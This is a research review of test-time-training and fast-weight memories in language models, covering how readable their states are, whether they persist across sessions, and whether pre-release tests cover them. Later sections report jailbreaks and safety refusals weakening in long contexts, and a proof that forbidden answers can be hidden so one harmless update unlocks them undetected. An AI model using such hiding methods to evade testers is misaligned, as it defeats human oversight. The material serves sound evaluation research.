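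This works because training gives different tokens vectors that are nearly at right angles. As the memory fills up, interference grows. For a memory of D by N numbers, a text with F facts and a vocabulary of V tokens, Koren and colleagues estimate the chance of recalling a fact correctly as

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With D and N both 64 and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives almost perfect recall for 16 facts, 97% for 64 facts and 44% for 256. They also prove that any recurrent memory of fixed size needs space at least proportional to F log V to recall facts reliably. Beyond that limit, no interpretability tool could recover all the facts, because the state no longer contains them.

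Models trained on ordinary text may not contain a tidy table of stored pairs. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that when a model is trained directly on recall, the number of pairs it can recall grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state. Standard language-model training did not reliably produce this ability.

### Memories trained to store the wrong thing

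Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that memories trained by key-value binding do not work by storing and retrieving key-value pairs. They studied LaCT, a TTT design that updates its memory in large chunks, and ViTTT, an image classifier that uses the same idea. Their language model had 760 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

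In the first experiment, trained models took more gradient steps on each input. The memory's error on its own key-value task fell, but the models got worse at predicting text and at generating new views of a scene. If the memory's function were to store pairs accurately, better storage should have improved these results, or at least not worsened them.

They then retrained the models from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that each update made the memory worse at returning the right value. In another test, they read the memory with keys in place of queries. Neither change did much damage:

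| Version | Language model: perplexity (lower is better) | Scene views: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classifier: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

A fourth piece of evidence is that the queries and keys in the scene-view model formed clearly separate clusters, so the model was reading its memory at addresses unlike those it had written to.

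The result on extra steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outer loop trained the rest of the model to use what one step leaves in the memory. More steps change the contents in a way the model was never trained to handle. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation. The result still matters for inspection because it means a low key-value error is a poor sign of a useful memory.

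### The memory as a sum over past tokens

Liu and colleagues explain these results by rewriting the layer. Let the memory network be f(x) = φ(x)W, where W is the last layer's matrix and φ is everything before it. Vectors are rows in this notation, so the query comes first. A gradient step on token i, with key kᵢ, changes W by

φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the step size times the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, with its sign reversed. Each later step adds another such product. After t tokens, W is therefore its trained starting value plus a sum of t products, and reading it with a query gives

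o = q̂ (S₀ + Σ k̂ᵢᵀ v̂ᵢ)

Here S₀ is the starting matrix, k̂ᵢ = φᵢ(kᵢ), v̂ᵢ = gᵢ, and q̂ is the query passed through the updated φ. This is linear attention, with keys, values and queries that the memory network has transformed.

The success of gradient ascent then makes sense. LaCT's loss is the negative dot product of the network's output and the value, so v̂ᵢ is the value times the step size. Ascent reverses the sign of v̂ᵢ, and the outer loop can cancel this by learning values with the opposite sign. Replacing queries with keys also leaves q̂ and k̂ different, because the model computes them with φ at different stages of updating.

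The sum helps interpretability because it separates the output into a part from the trained initial state, q̂S₀, and one part for each past token, (q̂ · k̂ᵢ) v̂ᵢ. Anyone with the log can compute these parts and see which tokens contributed most. *LaTIM* (2025) does a similar token-by-token analysis for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which have no attention scores to show where an output came from.

However, a token's share of the sum can differ from its effect on the answer. In the delta-rule example, the state (4.92, 2.56) is the sum of 3 × (1, 0) and 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8). Reading at (0.6, 0.8) returns 5, of which 1.8 comes from the first item and 3.2 from the second. If the model had never read the first item, the answer would still be 5, because the second write would have stored the full 5. It stored only 3.2 because the first item had already supplied 1.8. An auditor who wants to know what a sentence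 did to the memory therefore has to rerun the text without it.

A stored pair can also mislead. In the example, the second term holds 3.2, although the value in the text was 5. In a memory trained with gradient ascent, the terms can have the opposite sign from the values the layer computed. A term's meaning depends on how the outer loop trained the rest of the model to use it, so an inspector can't simply read the pairs as facts.

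### Where the sum stops being simple

The derivation assumes that the memory's last layer is linear and has no bias term. It covers memories trained by key-value binding and leaves out TTT-E2E, whose updates come from the final prediction loss.

If the inner loop also updates the earlier layers of the memory network, φ changes with every token. Each k̂ᵢ then depends on the tokens before it, and q̂ depends on all of them, so the terms of the sum are not independent contributions. LaCT also rescales its weights after each write, so the state is no longer a plain sum. Its updates go through an orthogonalising step, similar to Muon in ATLAS. This step is nonlinear, and LaCT applies it to a running total of several products, so Liu and colleagues' formula, which applies it to each token's product separately, is not exact.

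They did not test Titans but expect the same result to hold, and their theorems cover its momentum. The theorems do not include a forgetting gate, but a gate that shrinks the whole memory would only give older terms less weight. So Titans could have a similar sum, with the same complication from changing layers.

Some of this complexity may be unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues updated only the last layer, keeping φ fixed, LaCT's perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93. Removing weight normalisation as well gave 16.31, slightly better than the original. Reducing the layer to ordinary linear attention gave 16.80. At least in this model, making the memory easier to attribute to tokens reduced performance little or not at all.

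### Whether it still counts as memory

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that these layers do not memorise at test time goes too far, because linear attention is itself a fast-weight memory, as Schlag and colleagues had shown. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) also finds a gap in the argument from gradient ascent. For a dot-product loss like LaCT's, reversing the signs of the last layer's starting weights and of the matrix that reads its output turns a descent model into an ascent model that gives identical answers. So if both models had a working memory, we would expect them to perform equally well after retraining.

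Hu then stopped the memory updates in two released TTT-Linear models and tested them on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Perplexity rose from 12.8 to 54.2 in one model and from 11.3 to 50.6 in the other. The book may have been in the training data, but the text was the same with and without updates, so the models clearly depended on what the updates stored. Reversing the gradient without retraining raised perplexity much further, to 2,596 and 1,530.

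These models use a squared-error loss, so part of each gradient comes from the memory's current output. When Hu removed that part and kept the size of each write the same, perplexity rose by less than 3%. This does not show how much the memory relies on correcting old contents, because the rest of each gradient still depended on the memory's current state. The released code also trains the memory to return the value minus the key, which is another reason to check the implementation before interpreting a stored pair.

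*GradMem* (2026) tested LaCT and TTT-Linear on retrieving values by key. When there were many key-value pairs, LaCT's best runs outperformed *GradMem*'s own method with a single write step, so LaCT can evidently store pairs if training requires it. The results of Liu and colleagues are better evidence about encoding. A memory can hold information from the text in a different form from the one its inner loss suggests.

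### Decoding concepts from recurrent states

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to read memory states in pretrained language models. They measured how small changes in a layer's state affect the model's final hidden vectors, then averaged these effects over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The average gives a fixed translation, or lens, from a memory state to a ranked list of tokens. They fitted a similar lens to the ordinary hidden vectors for comparison.

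The test measured whether a lens could find unstated concepts that the model could use to reach an answer. For example, one prompt asked what borders the US state with the Space Needle to the north. The model could reach "Canada" through "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions. A score of 1 means the concept always ranked first in at least one layer, and a score near 0 means it almost never reached the top 100. The table shows results for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters.

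| Task | Hidden vectors | Memory state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

The memory state was easier to read than the hidden vectors on all these tasks and on a sixth, translation. But on poetry, the state scored only 0.052 more than a control with scrambled coordinates. Three other Mamba models gave similar results, with the state ahead on four or five of the six tasks.

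The state also kept some concepts readable for longer. In one layer, "Seattle" ranked first in the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, but dropped out of the hidden vectors' top 100 in between. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, the model correctly answered 5 even though "May" never reached the state's top 100. "May" was readable in the hidden vectors near the end. Failing to find something in the memory is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

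The readout also recovered only some of the words the model had read. When the model was most of the way through a list of 80, about seven of the earlier words appeared among the lens's top five tokens in at least one layer. A different decomposition of the same states found about 19. Neither figure measures how many words the memory held.

### Changing what the memory holds

A decoder could detect patterns that the model never uses, so researchers also edit a state and check whether the output changes as predicted. When Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in both the hidden vectors and the state of Mamba-2, the new concept appeared among the top five next tokens in 333 of 335 trials. An older editing method succeeded in 114 trials.

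Getting the model to use the new concept was much harder. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a physicist's first name, the model should answer "Isaac", but edited models often answered "Newton". With the older method, Mamba-2 gave the requested answer in 7 of 90 trials, and Pythia, a Transformer of similar size, did so in 5. Mamba-2 had answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, so weak reasoning probably explains some of its failures. An earlier study by the same researchers reached 47 of 90 in a much larger Transformer with a different kind of edit.

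Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, used a sparse autoencoder to study single writes instead of whole states. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of recurring patterns and describes each example as a combination of a few of them. Young gave every pattern the same form as a write in Gated DeltaNet, one key times one value, so that a pattern could replace a real write. Some patterns had recognisable triggers. One appeared at punctuation next to list numbers, and another at pieces of newly introduced names.

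In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, Young replaced each real write with the pattern that the autoencoder activated most strongly at that token. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. This is a fairly weak test, because a pattern can do better than deletion and still change the output considerably. A formula gave a stronger result. It predicted how much a small addition to the memory would change a later token's score, and across eight patterns it typically explained 98% of the variation. The formula uses the forgetting gates, the later query and the model's output weights, and nothing in it was fitted to the measured changes.

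The same approach worked less well in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the patterns beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the states more accurately than in the smaller model. The formula also failed on that model and on Mamba-2. Even in the small model, when Young used the formula to choose single edits that should promote a given token, it got the direction of the effect right 85% of the time but had little success with the size. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start reproduced under 1% of the individual patterns, so labels made for one dictionary would mostly not carry over to the next.

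### Vectors in a pool

*Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026), which proposes a more readable kind of memory, calls the group of designs that includes MemoryLLM, M+ and Titans "largely opaque and difficult to interpret". None of the decoding studies above examined these three designs.

Work on other compressed vectors suggests that whether a memory can be read depends more on its training objective than on its being made of vectors. *Memory Tokens* (2025) trained a vector for each text so that an unchanged language model could reproduce the text from it. This worked with models of at least 8 billion parameters. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) trained a model to compress its likely response to an input into a few vectors. When the training included reconstructing the response, the vectors decoded into sensible language. Without that objective, the vectors were just as usable for comparing texts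 but decoded into nonsense.

MemoryLLM's training rewards vectors that help predict the rest of a document, which is closer to the case where the memory can be read. Its developers could add a reconstruction objective and test whether the model can repeat each stored passage. But a passage whose information has spread into later vectors would be harder to recover this way. A correct reconstruction also would not show how the vectors affect answers on other subjects.

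### Compared with trained weights and hidden vectors

Current evidence suggests that Mamba states are about as readable as the same models' hidden vectors, and often more so. The claim that a memory is as hard to read as trained weights is therefore too strong for these states. An inspector with the log can also trace each write to a token or chunk of text, which nobody can do for an ordinary weight.

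The advantage is smaller in deep layers. *MemoryLLM: Plug-n-Play Interpretable Feed-Forward Memory for Transformers* (2026), which describes a different system with the same name, explains why ordinary feed-forward weights are hard to match to tokens. By the time a hidden vector reaches a middle layer, it mixes information from many tokens, so the layer's keys have no simple counterpart in the text. Fast weights written from those vectors are hard to match to tokens for the same reason. In-Place TTT and TTT-E2E even write to the feed-forward networks.

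Another concern is that Wang and Reid fitted their lenses to passages of at most 128 tokens, whereas people want these memories for very long texts. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, found that recurrent models trained on tables of up to 1,000 rows got worse beyond two to four times that length. The states in deeper layers kept drifting in direction, although a separate test showed that they had enough capacity for the task. A lens fitted to short texts could lose accuracy on states like these, and the inspector might not notice.

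### Predicting behaviour from the state alone

In the most informative test, one team would run a Titans or MemoryLLM model on long texts, some with planted false facts, some with instructions that apply only to certain requests, and some with nothing unusual. A second team would receive the weights and the saved memory states, but not the texts. Before anyone put a list of questions to the model, the second team would predict its answers and say which memories contained something planted.

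The second team would not be allowed to load the state and ask the model the questions, because that would be black-box evaluation. Its predictions should be compared with those of a third team that knows only the weights and the general subject of each text, since many answers would be easy to guess. Wrongly declaring a memory clean would count as a separate kind of error. Decoding studies so far have mostly looked for concepts the researchers already knew were there, so they give little evidence of how often an inspector would miss something unexpected.

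## Whether the memory outlasts a conversation

A memory that the software clears after each text can't drift over months or carry one user's input to another. What the operator does with the memory state determines which texts can affect an answer:

| What the operator does with the memory state | Texts that can affect the current answer |
|---|---|
| Resets it after every text | The current text |
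| Saves it after a fixed opening and starts later requests from there | The opening and the current text |
| Keeps one state for each user | Everything that user has entered since the last reset |
| Runs one state for everyone | Everything anyone has entered since the last reset |
| Moves its contents into lasting weights | Everything moved so far, even after a reset |

### Most designs start afresh

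*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent design. All the model's layers read and write one shared memory, whereas in LaCT each layer has its own. The model updates this memory after each chunk of 4,096 tokens. The fast weights return to their learned starting values between texts, and the slow weights stay fixed throughout use. The model doesn't need to write the last chunk of a text to memory, because nothing will read it afterwards.

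In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training" because typically no learning or skill carries over to a new text once the memory is cleared.

Training also makes these memories better suited to short runs. Cai and colleagues' outer loop used texts of 32,000 tokens, so a memory that ran for months would be far outside the conditions its update rule was trained for. Evidence on such long runs is limited and mixed. MemoryLLM still answered questions about its latest passage after 650,000 updates, but a Titans memory slowly got worse when it kept updating while the rest of the model stayed frozen.

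### Saving a state

Resetting the memory is still a choice made in software. A memory state is a set of numbers, so an operator can save it to disk and load it later, for the same user or a different one. As with Titans, the saved copy must include any momentum, and for Cai and colleagues' design it must also include the running totals behind the fast weights.

Saving a state does not preserve everything written to it. With a decay gate that keeps 99.9% of the memory at each token, a memory that had run for a year would hold little except the last few thousand tokens. Gates closer to 1 keep old contents for much longer, and a model can learn different gates for different layers. A sentence can therefore fade from the memory before the operator deletes the saved state.

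### Fast weights in released models

Some large released models now contain fast-weight layers. The Chinese company Moonshot built Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), as Kimi's launch announcement from July 2026 explains. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, had introduced KDA as an extension of Gated DeltaNet. Before each delta-rule write, KDA shrinks the memory:

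M ← M D

D is a diagonal matrix with a separate decay factor for each number in the key, while Gated DeltaNet uses one factor for a head's whole memory. A KDA layer can therefore quickly forget what it stored at some addresses and keep the rest.

SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers in Kimi K3. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each KDA head holds a single 128-by-128 matrix instead of a growing cache. The technical report for another large model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), describes the same three-to-one mix of KDA and full attention, and says that Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet. In the report's experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

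Kimi K3's KDA matrices don't give it a memory of past conversations. Kimi warns developers that their software must send the model's earlier reasoning back to it, or its output quality may become highly unstable. Developers probably wouldn't need to do this if the matrices carried a conversation from one request to the next. The text is the lasting record, and the model rebuilds its memory state from it.

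The software that runs Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because it saves memory states. In a coding session, each request usually repeats the earlier turns and adds something at the end. Prefix caching loads saved results for the repeated part instead of processing it again. This is easy with an ordinary key-value cache, where the entries for the shared opening can be separated from the later ones. A KDA matrix combines them, so the software must save a copy before the later tokens are mixed in. Moonshot wrote its own implementation for vLLM, an open-source program for running models. The company reports that more than 90% of lookups in coding work find a saved result, and it charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input instead of $3.00.

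One company already saves and reloads fast-weight states routinely. Apart from rounding, a state saved this way is the same one the model would compute by reading the same opening text again, so it can't bring in anything from another user's conversation unless the same words are also in the current request.

### Lasting memory in products is text

Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can use the same store at once, and a log records which agent and session each memory came from.

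Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) adds a process called dreaming, which organises these memories and corrects mistakes in them. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's definition of agent memory excludes weight changes, learning within a single conversation, and the summaries Claude writes when it runs out of room. Dreaming in this sense is therefore different from research that changes weights, though the name could cause the two to be confused.

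*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) gives an example from the same research. While playing a video game, Claude noted the wrong position for a building and repeatedly fell into the same traps as a result. During dreaming, it compared the note with the original log, found the error and rewrote the note. It later got through that part of the game. A fast-weight memory would have no separate entry to rewrite in this way.

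The number of notes also mattered. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, recorded almost everything and had 413 files after 10,000 steps, many of which were soon out of date. It won one of the game's badges. Fable 5 kept 9 files of strategies, plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the file count can't explain the whole difference.

Products already have lasting memory that several agents can share, but it is stored as text. Legibility would become a pressing worry only if an operator kept neural states in the same way. A company could do this without announcing it, but the public descriptions of Claude's memory and of Kimi K3 suggest that neither works this way. *The sleep framework*, a Google Research post from October 27, 2026, likewise describes modern language models as largely static once deployed.

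### What an update leaves behind

Saving neural states would make more sense if a model could use them later, but the evidence that it can is weaker than the word "memory" implies. *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity*, by Song, Chen and colleagues, classifies 24 papers available by April 2026 according to the strongest claim each paper's experiments support.

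| Level | What the experiments show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| S (stream) | The model predicts or performs better on the current text, subject or task | TTT layers, LaCT, In-Place TTT, TTT-E2E |
| B (bridge) | The model's state holds information that targeted tests can detect | MemoryLLM |
| D (deployment) | Something a user mentioned once changes later behaviour, after the original text is gone | Existing benchmarks set such tasks for assistants |

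Level D requires the model to cope with rewording, delay and later corrections, and to leave unrelated behaviour alone. Most of the evidence fell below this level. Song and colleagues complain that people cite level-S results to support level-D claims, such as the claim that an assistant will learn its user's preferences.

The audit measures what researchers have tested, so a low level doesn't mean that a method would fail. Many of the papers at level S never claimed lasting memory, and researchers have no reason to test for it in a design that resets after each text. Level B seems slightly strict for MemoryLLM, since its developers tested reworded questions, unrelated facts and retention after further writes, but they did not test whether a user's remark changed the model's behaviour in a later session.

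Song and colleagues also ran an experiment to show why lower loss is not enough. They gave each of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, a sentence containing an invented access code. They updated a small set of added weights with one gradient step on the sentence, then removed the sentence and asked the model for the code.

The update worked by the usual measures. It lowered the loss on the sentence by 0.97 to 1.22 and the loss on the correct answer by 0.50 to 0.67. But none of the models produced a single code in 48 attempts, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed. Both results are possible because a fall of 0.69 in the loss only doubles a probability. If the probability of the right code rises from 1% to 2%, the model will still give a different answer.

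After a stronger update, the smallest model gave the right code for 73% of direct questions and 54% of reworded ones, but it passed only 10% of checks on unrelated behaviour, down from 98%. An update can therefore fail either by producing no recall or by damaging much of what the model could already do.

Corrections were also difficult. When a second sentence replaced the old code with a new one, in all 72 trials the model updated by a single step gave neither code. With a text memory that overwrote the old entry, the model gave only the new code in 68 of 72 trials. Text memory can also fail at retrieval. A keyword search always found the right sentence in an easy version of the task, but never ranked it first when similar sentences served as decoys.

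These were ordinary Qwen3 models that no outer loop had prepared to learn from one step. Tandon and colleagues had already found that gradient steps barely help without this preparation, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a Titans or TTT-E2E memory would perform. It does support the narrower conclusion that researchers who claim lasting memory should test recall directly. However, an auditor who asked the model what it remembered after the single step would have found nothing, even though the update had measurably changed its predictions.

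### Google's sleep framework

The clearest proposal for making temporary memory last comes from Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*. Most of them work at Google Research, and two worked on Titans. They observe that a model loses what it learns from its prompt when the session ends, and they propose alternating between a wake phase, in which the model processes new input, and a sleep phase, in which it stops taking input and works on what it already holds.

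The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different speeds. For example, a fast block might update every 1,000 steps and the next one every 10,000. Each update of the fast block can overwrite what it held, so the model enters a sleep phase just before the update and copies the fast block's contents into the slower block. In this example, this copying happens ten times before the slower block's own update.

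This copying is the first part of sleep, called memory consolidation. It works as follows:

1. The model calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small new component, called an expert, to the slower block. The expert consists of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers than a full layer.
3. The current model acts as the teacher. The student is the same model with the fast block already updated and the new expert in place.
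4. Training changes only the new expert, until the student's predictions match the teacher's.
5. The model applies the fast block's new weights, clears any experts that earlier sleeps had added to that block, and switches on the new expert.

The new expert thus learns to make up for what the fast block is about to lose. No step copies stored keys and values or the original text. What moves is the teacher's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it gives to each next token on texts that the teacher and the student write themselves:

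loss = (1 − λ) × (mismatch on the teacher's texts) + λ × (mismatch on the student's texts)

Here λ sets the balance between the two kinds of text. Behrouz and colleagues found that matching probabilities was not enough, because the student had the knowledge but made little use of it. So they also give the student the beginning of one of the teacher's texts and reward it for a continuation similar to the teacher's. One part of the reward is for the same meaning, and the other is for similar wording. For example, if two edits would turn a ten-token continuation into the teacher's, the wording part is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, but continuations that differ too much get nothing.

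In dreaming, the second part of sleep, the model writes synthetic training texts while the relevant material is in its context, and a randomly chosen expert mixes in unrelated knowledge. The model keeps the texts that would change its weights the most, plus a few random ones. A separate copy of the model trains on each text. If that copy then does better on the task, the model receives a reward, so over time it learns to write useful training texts.

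In one test, the model learned passages from the SQuAD dataset and then answered questions about them without seeing the passages. The table gives accuracy in percent. SEAL is an earlier method that also trains a model on texts the model writes for itself.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
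| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| The same without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the improvement depends on dreaming, in which the model trains on text it wrote itself. Without dreaming, sleep adds only about 4 points to the unmodified model, compared with 17 and 14 points for the full method. The step that moves temporary memory into lasting weights therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the result. The full method's lead over SEAL is 2 to 3 points.

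Consolidation looks more important when a model learns one thing after another. In a translation test, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, neither of which was in their training data. With both languages only in the prompt, performance largely fell back to its level before any learning. With three stages of consolidation, the models did nearly as well as when they learned each language alone. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 73.8% to 79.2% on one year's problems from the AIME, a math competition, and from 68.1% to 69.0% on the next year's. Leaving out the added parameters reduced these scores by only about one point.

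By Song and colleagues' standard, the SQuAD result is stronger evidence than a lower loss, because the passage is no longer in the context when the question is asked. It would probably still count as level B, since they put SEAL at that level and the SQuAD test follows SEAL's. The result doesn't show whether one remark in a conversation would survive months of further sleep, or how that remark would affect unrelated answers.

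Other researchers use the word "sleep" for a more modest process. Turing Post contrasts the Google paper with one in which a model makes extra passes over recent text before clearing it from its context. Those passes help the model reason about that text afterward, but they are not meant to build lasting knowledge.

If an operator adopted Google's version, clearing the fast block would no longer restore the model that its developers tested, because the experts in the slower block would remain. Those experts had no trained contents at release. A transcript would not be enough to reconstruct them, because they learned from texts that the model generated during its sleep phase. Those texts are readable, so an operator who saved them could check what the model was trained on. To restore the released version, the operator would have to switch off every added expert and put back the original weights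 of each block that had updated.

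## Whether tests before release cover the states reached in use

The states that tests before release can cover depend on when the memory changes. If it changes only while the model reads a text, ordinary tests already run the update rule, so coverage depends on which texts the testers tried. If the operator changes parameters between sessions, as in Google's sleep framework, later users get a different model from the one that passed the tests.

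A memory saved across sessions belongs in the same category as one updated within a single text, as long as the update rule stays fixed. The model is still applying the same rule as in the tests, but to a much longer history.

### Which histories the tests reach

Testers can't try every history. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of just ten tokens. As with ordinary models, testers have to sample, which works if the model behaves much the same on untested texts as on tested ones. This may stop being true for a model with a fixed-size memory as texts get longer.

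Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this in Mamba-2 and similar models. These models can in principle process text of any length, but several began to predict badly soon after the text exceeded the length of their training texts. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the numbers in the memory state were spread almost twice as widely at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. To explain the failures, they propose the "unexplored states hypothesis", that training on short texts teaches a model to work only with the states that arise early in a text.

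To test this, researchers gave models a little extra training in which each text started from the final state of an unrelated text instead of an empty memory. After 500 such steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens kept working on texts of up to 128,000. The models had needed training on a wider range of states, which did not require long texts.

These experiments measured prediction and recall, not safety. But a test set can have the same gap as a training set. If nearly all its prompts are short, it covers almost only the model's early states.

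Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also offer a way to measure how far back the history matters. Their "effective remembrance" compares the model's next-token probabilities after the whole text, q, with its probabilities after only the recent part, q′:

½ Σ |q(token) − q′(token)|

Suppose the whole text makes "Tom" 90% likely and "Ines" 10%, while the recent part alone gives 60% and 40%. The score is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A score near zero means the earlier text hardly affects the next word, so testers have less reason to vary it. But the average could be near zero even if a single early instruction matters a great deal.

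### Safety late in a long input

Most evidence on how safety changes with context length comes from models with fixed weights. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on harmful and harmless tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

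A change in refusals is hard to interpret when the model also gets worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. Newer models may handle long prompts better, but for two of these four models, the refusal rate on short prompts was clearly a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

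In that experiment, the extra text was only padding. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) instead simulated users who kept pursuing the same harmful goal over a long conversation. The share of safe responses declined in models from several developers, so a good result on the first turn did not guarantee good results later. Neither study involved fast weights, so ordinary models already have this problem. A model with self-updating memory has it too, and the memory may make it worse. For example, a safety instruction at the start of a text could fade from a memory with a decay gate once the instruction has left the attention window.

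*Safin-1* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes models that keep part of their safety training in memory. As the model reads, it saves snapshots of its memory state, and a router sets how much each token draws on each snapshot. The developers froze the model and trained one extra state, the Safety State, which the router can select in the same way. Adding it reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, by 42% in a 4-billion-parameter model and by 52% in a larger one.

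Testers can remove the Safety State and measure what it contributes, which is hard to do with safety training spread through the weights. But the router divides its weight among the Safety State and the snapshots, and the number of snapshots grows with the text. *Safin-1* takes one snapshot every 512 tokens in its smaller experiments, and at that spacing a text of 128,000 tokens produces 250 snapshots. Tests on short prompts would not reveal whether the router still uses the Safety State that late in a text.

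### Two models that no query can tell apart

When parameters change between sessions, even unlimited sampling before release may not be enough. Bakman and colleagues call a model aligned in the static sense if it never produces any input-output pair on a forbidden list, such as a request for help making a bomb answered with usable instructions. They call it robust to an update if this remains true after one gradient step on a given set of data, whatever the step size. They prove that a model can be aligned without being robust, and that no amount of querying the model before the update can determine whether it is robust.

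The reason is that different weights can compute the same function. Take a network with two weights:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

The model f(x) = w₁w₂x returns x with weights (1, 1) and with weights (10, 0.1), so the two versions give the same output for every input. We then train each version for one step towards the target 2 at x = 1, with the loss ½(f − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.01. Both outputs start at 1, so both errors are −1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight, so a large w₁ causes a large change in w₂.

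| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Change in w₁ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Change in w₂ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Weights after the step | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output at x = 1 after the step | 1.02 | 2.00 |

The same training example barely changes one model's output and moves the other's to the target. For a small step, the output changes by about 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²). The sum in brackets is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second, so anyone who can see the weights can predict the difference before any update.

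In this example, both models move towards the target and differ only in speed. With wider layers, they can differ in more than speed. If W₁ and W₂ are matrices, a developer can replace them with A W₁ and W₂ A⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but the gradients change. Bakman and colleagues prove that, for any chosen output, some choice of A makes a single step on harmless data produce that output on a different input. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a developer can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to the layer's width.

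The proof assumes that the model makes some error on the update data, since otherwise there is no gradient. It also assumes that the layer's representations of the update data and the chosen input overlap somewhat but don't point in exactly the same direction. The proof updates only the last two layers and uses a squared-error loss, though Bakman and colleagues say that it extends to many other losses.

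### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that fragile models exist, but not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that passed tests of safety, honesty and privacy and then failed badly after one harmless update. The ordinary models used for comparison changed much less. On one set of harmful requests, an ordinary Llama model gave safe responses 97.5% of the time before the same update and 97.3% afterwards. An ordinary Mistral model fell from 85.2% to 80.9%, and to 78.6% after the worst of four harmless updates. At ten times the step size, the Mistral model broke down altogether.

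Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such fragility arises in normal training. They also concede that thorough enough testing might catch the fragile language models they produced, because these models, unlike those constructed in the theorem, do not behave exactly like robust ones before the update.

The result is also limited to black-box tests of a model that is not updated during testing. A tester who can run the update and then query the model again would see 1.02 in one case and 2.00 in the other. Tests of models that are updated between sessions should therefore include more than one kind of update, because the fragile models failed after some harmless updates and hardly changed after others.

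### A small memory with a trained update rule

The impossibility result does not directly apply to a memory that updates within a text. In Titans, the model's output on the second token already reflects the memory update from the first, so a tester could tell from inputs and outputs alone if the memory's starting weights made it unusually sensitive, as (10, 0.1) does. A rare phrase could still trigger behaviour that never appeared in the tests, but this is also true of models with fixed weights.

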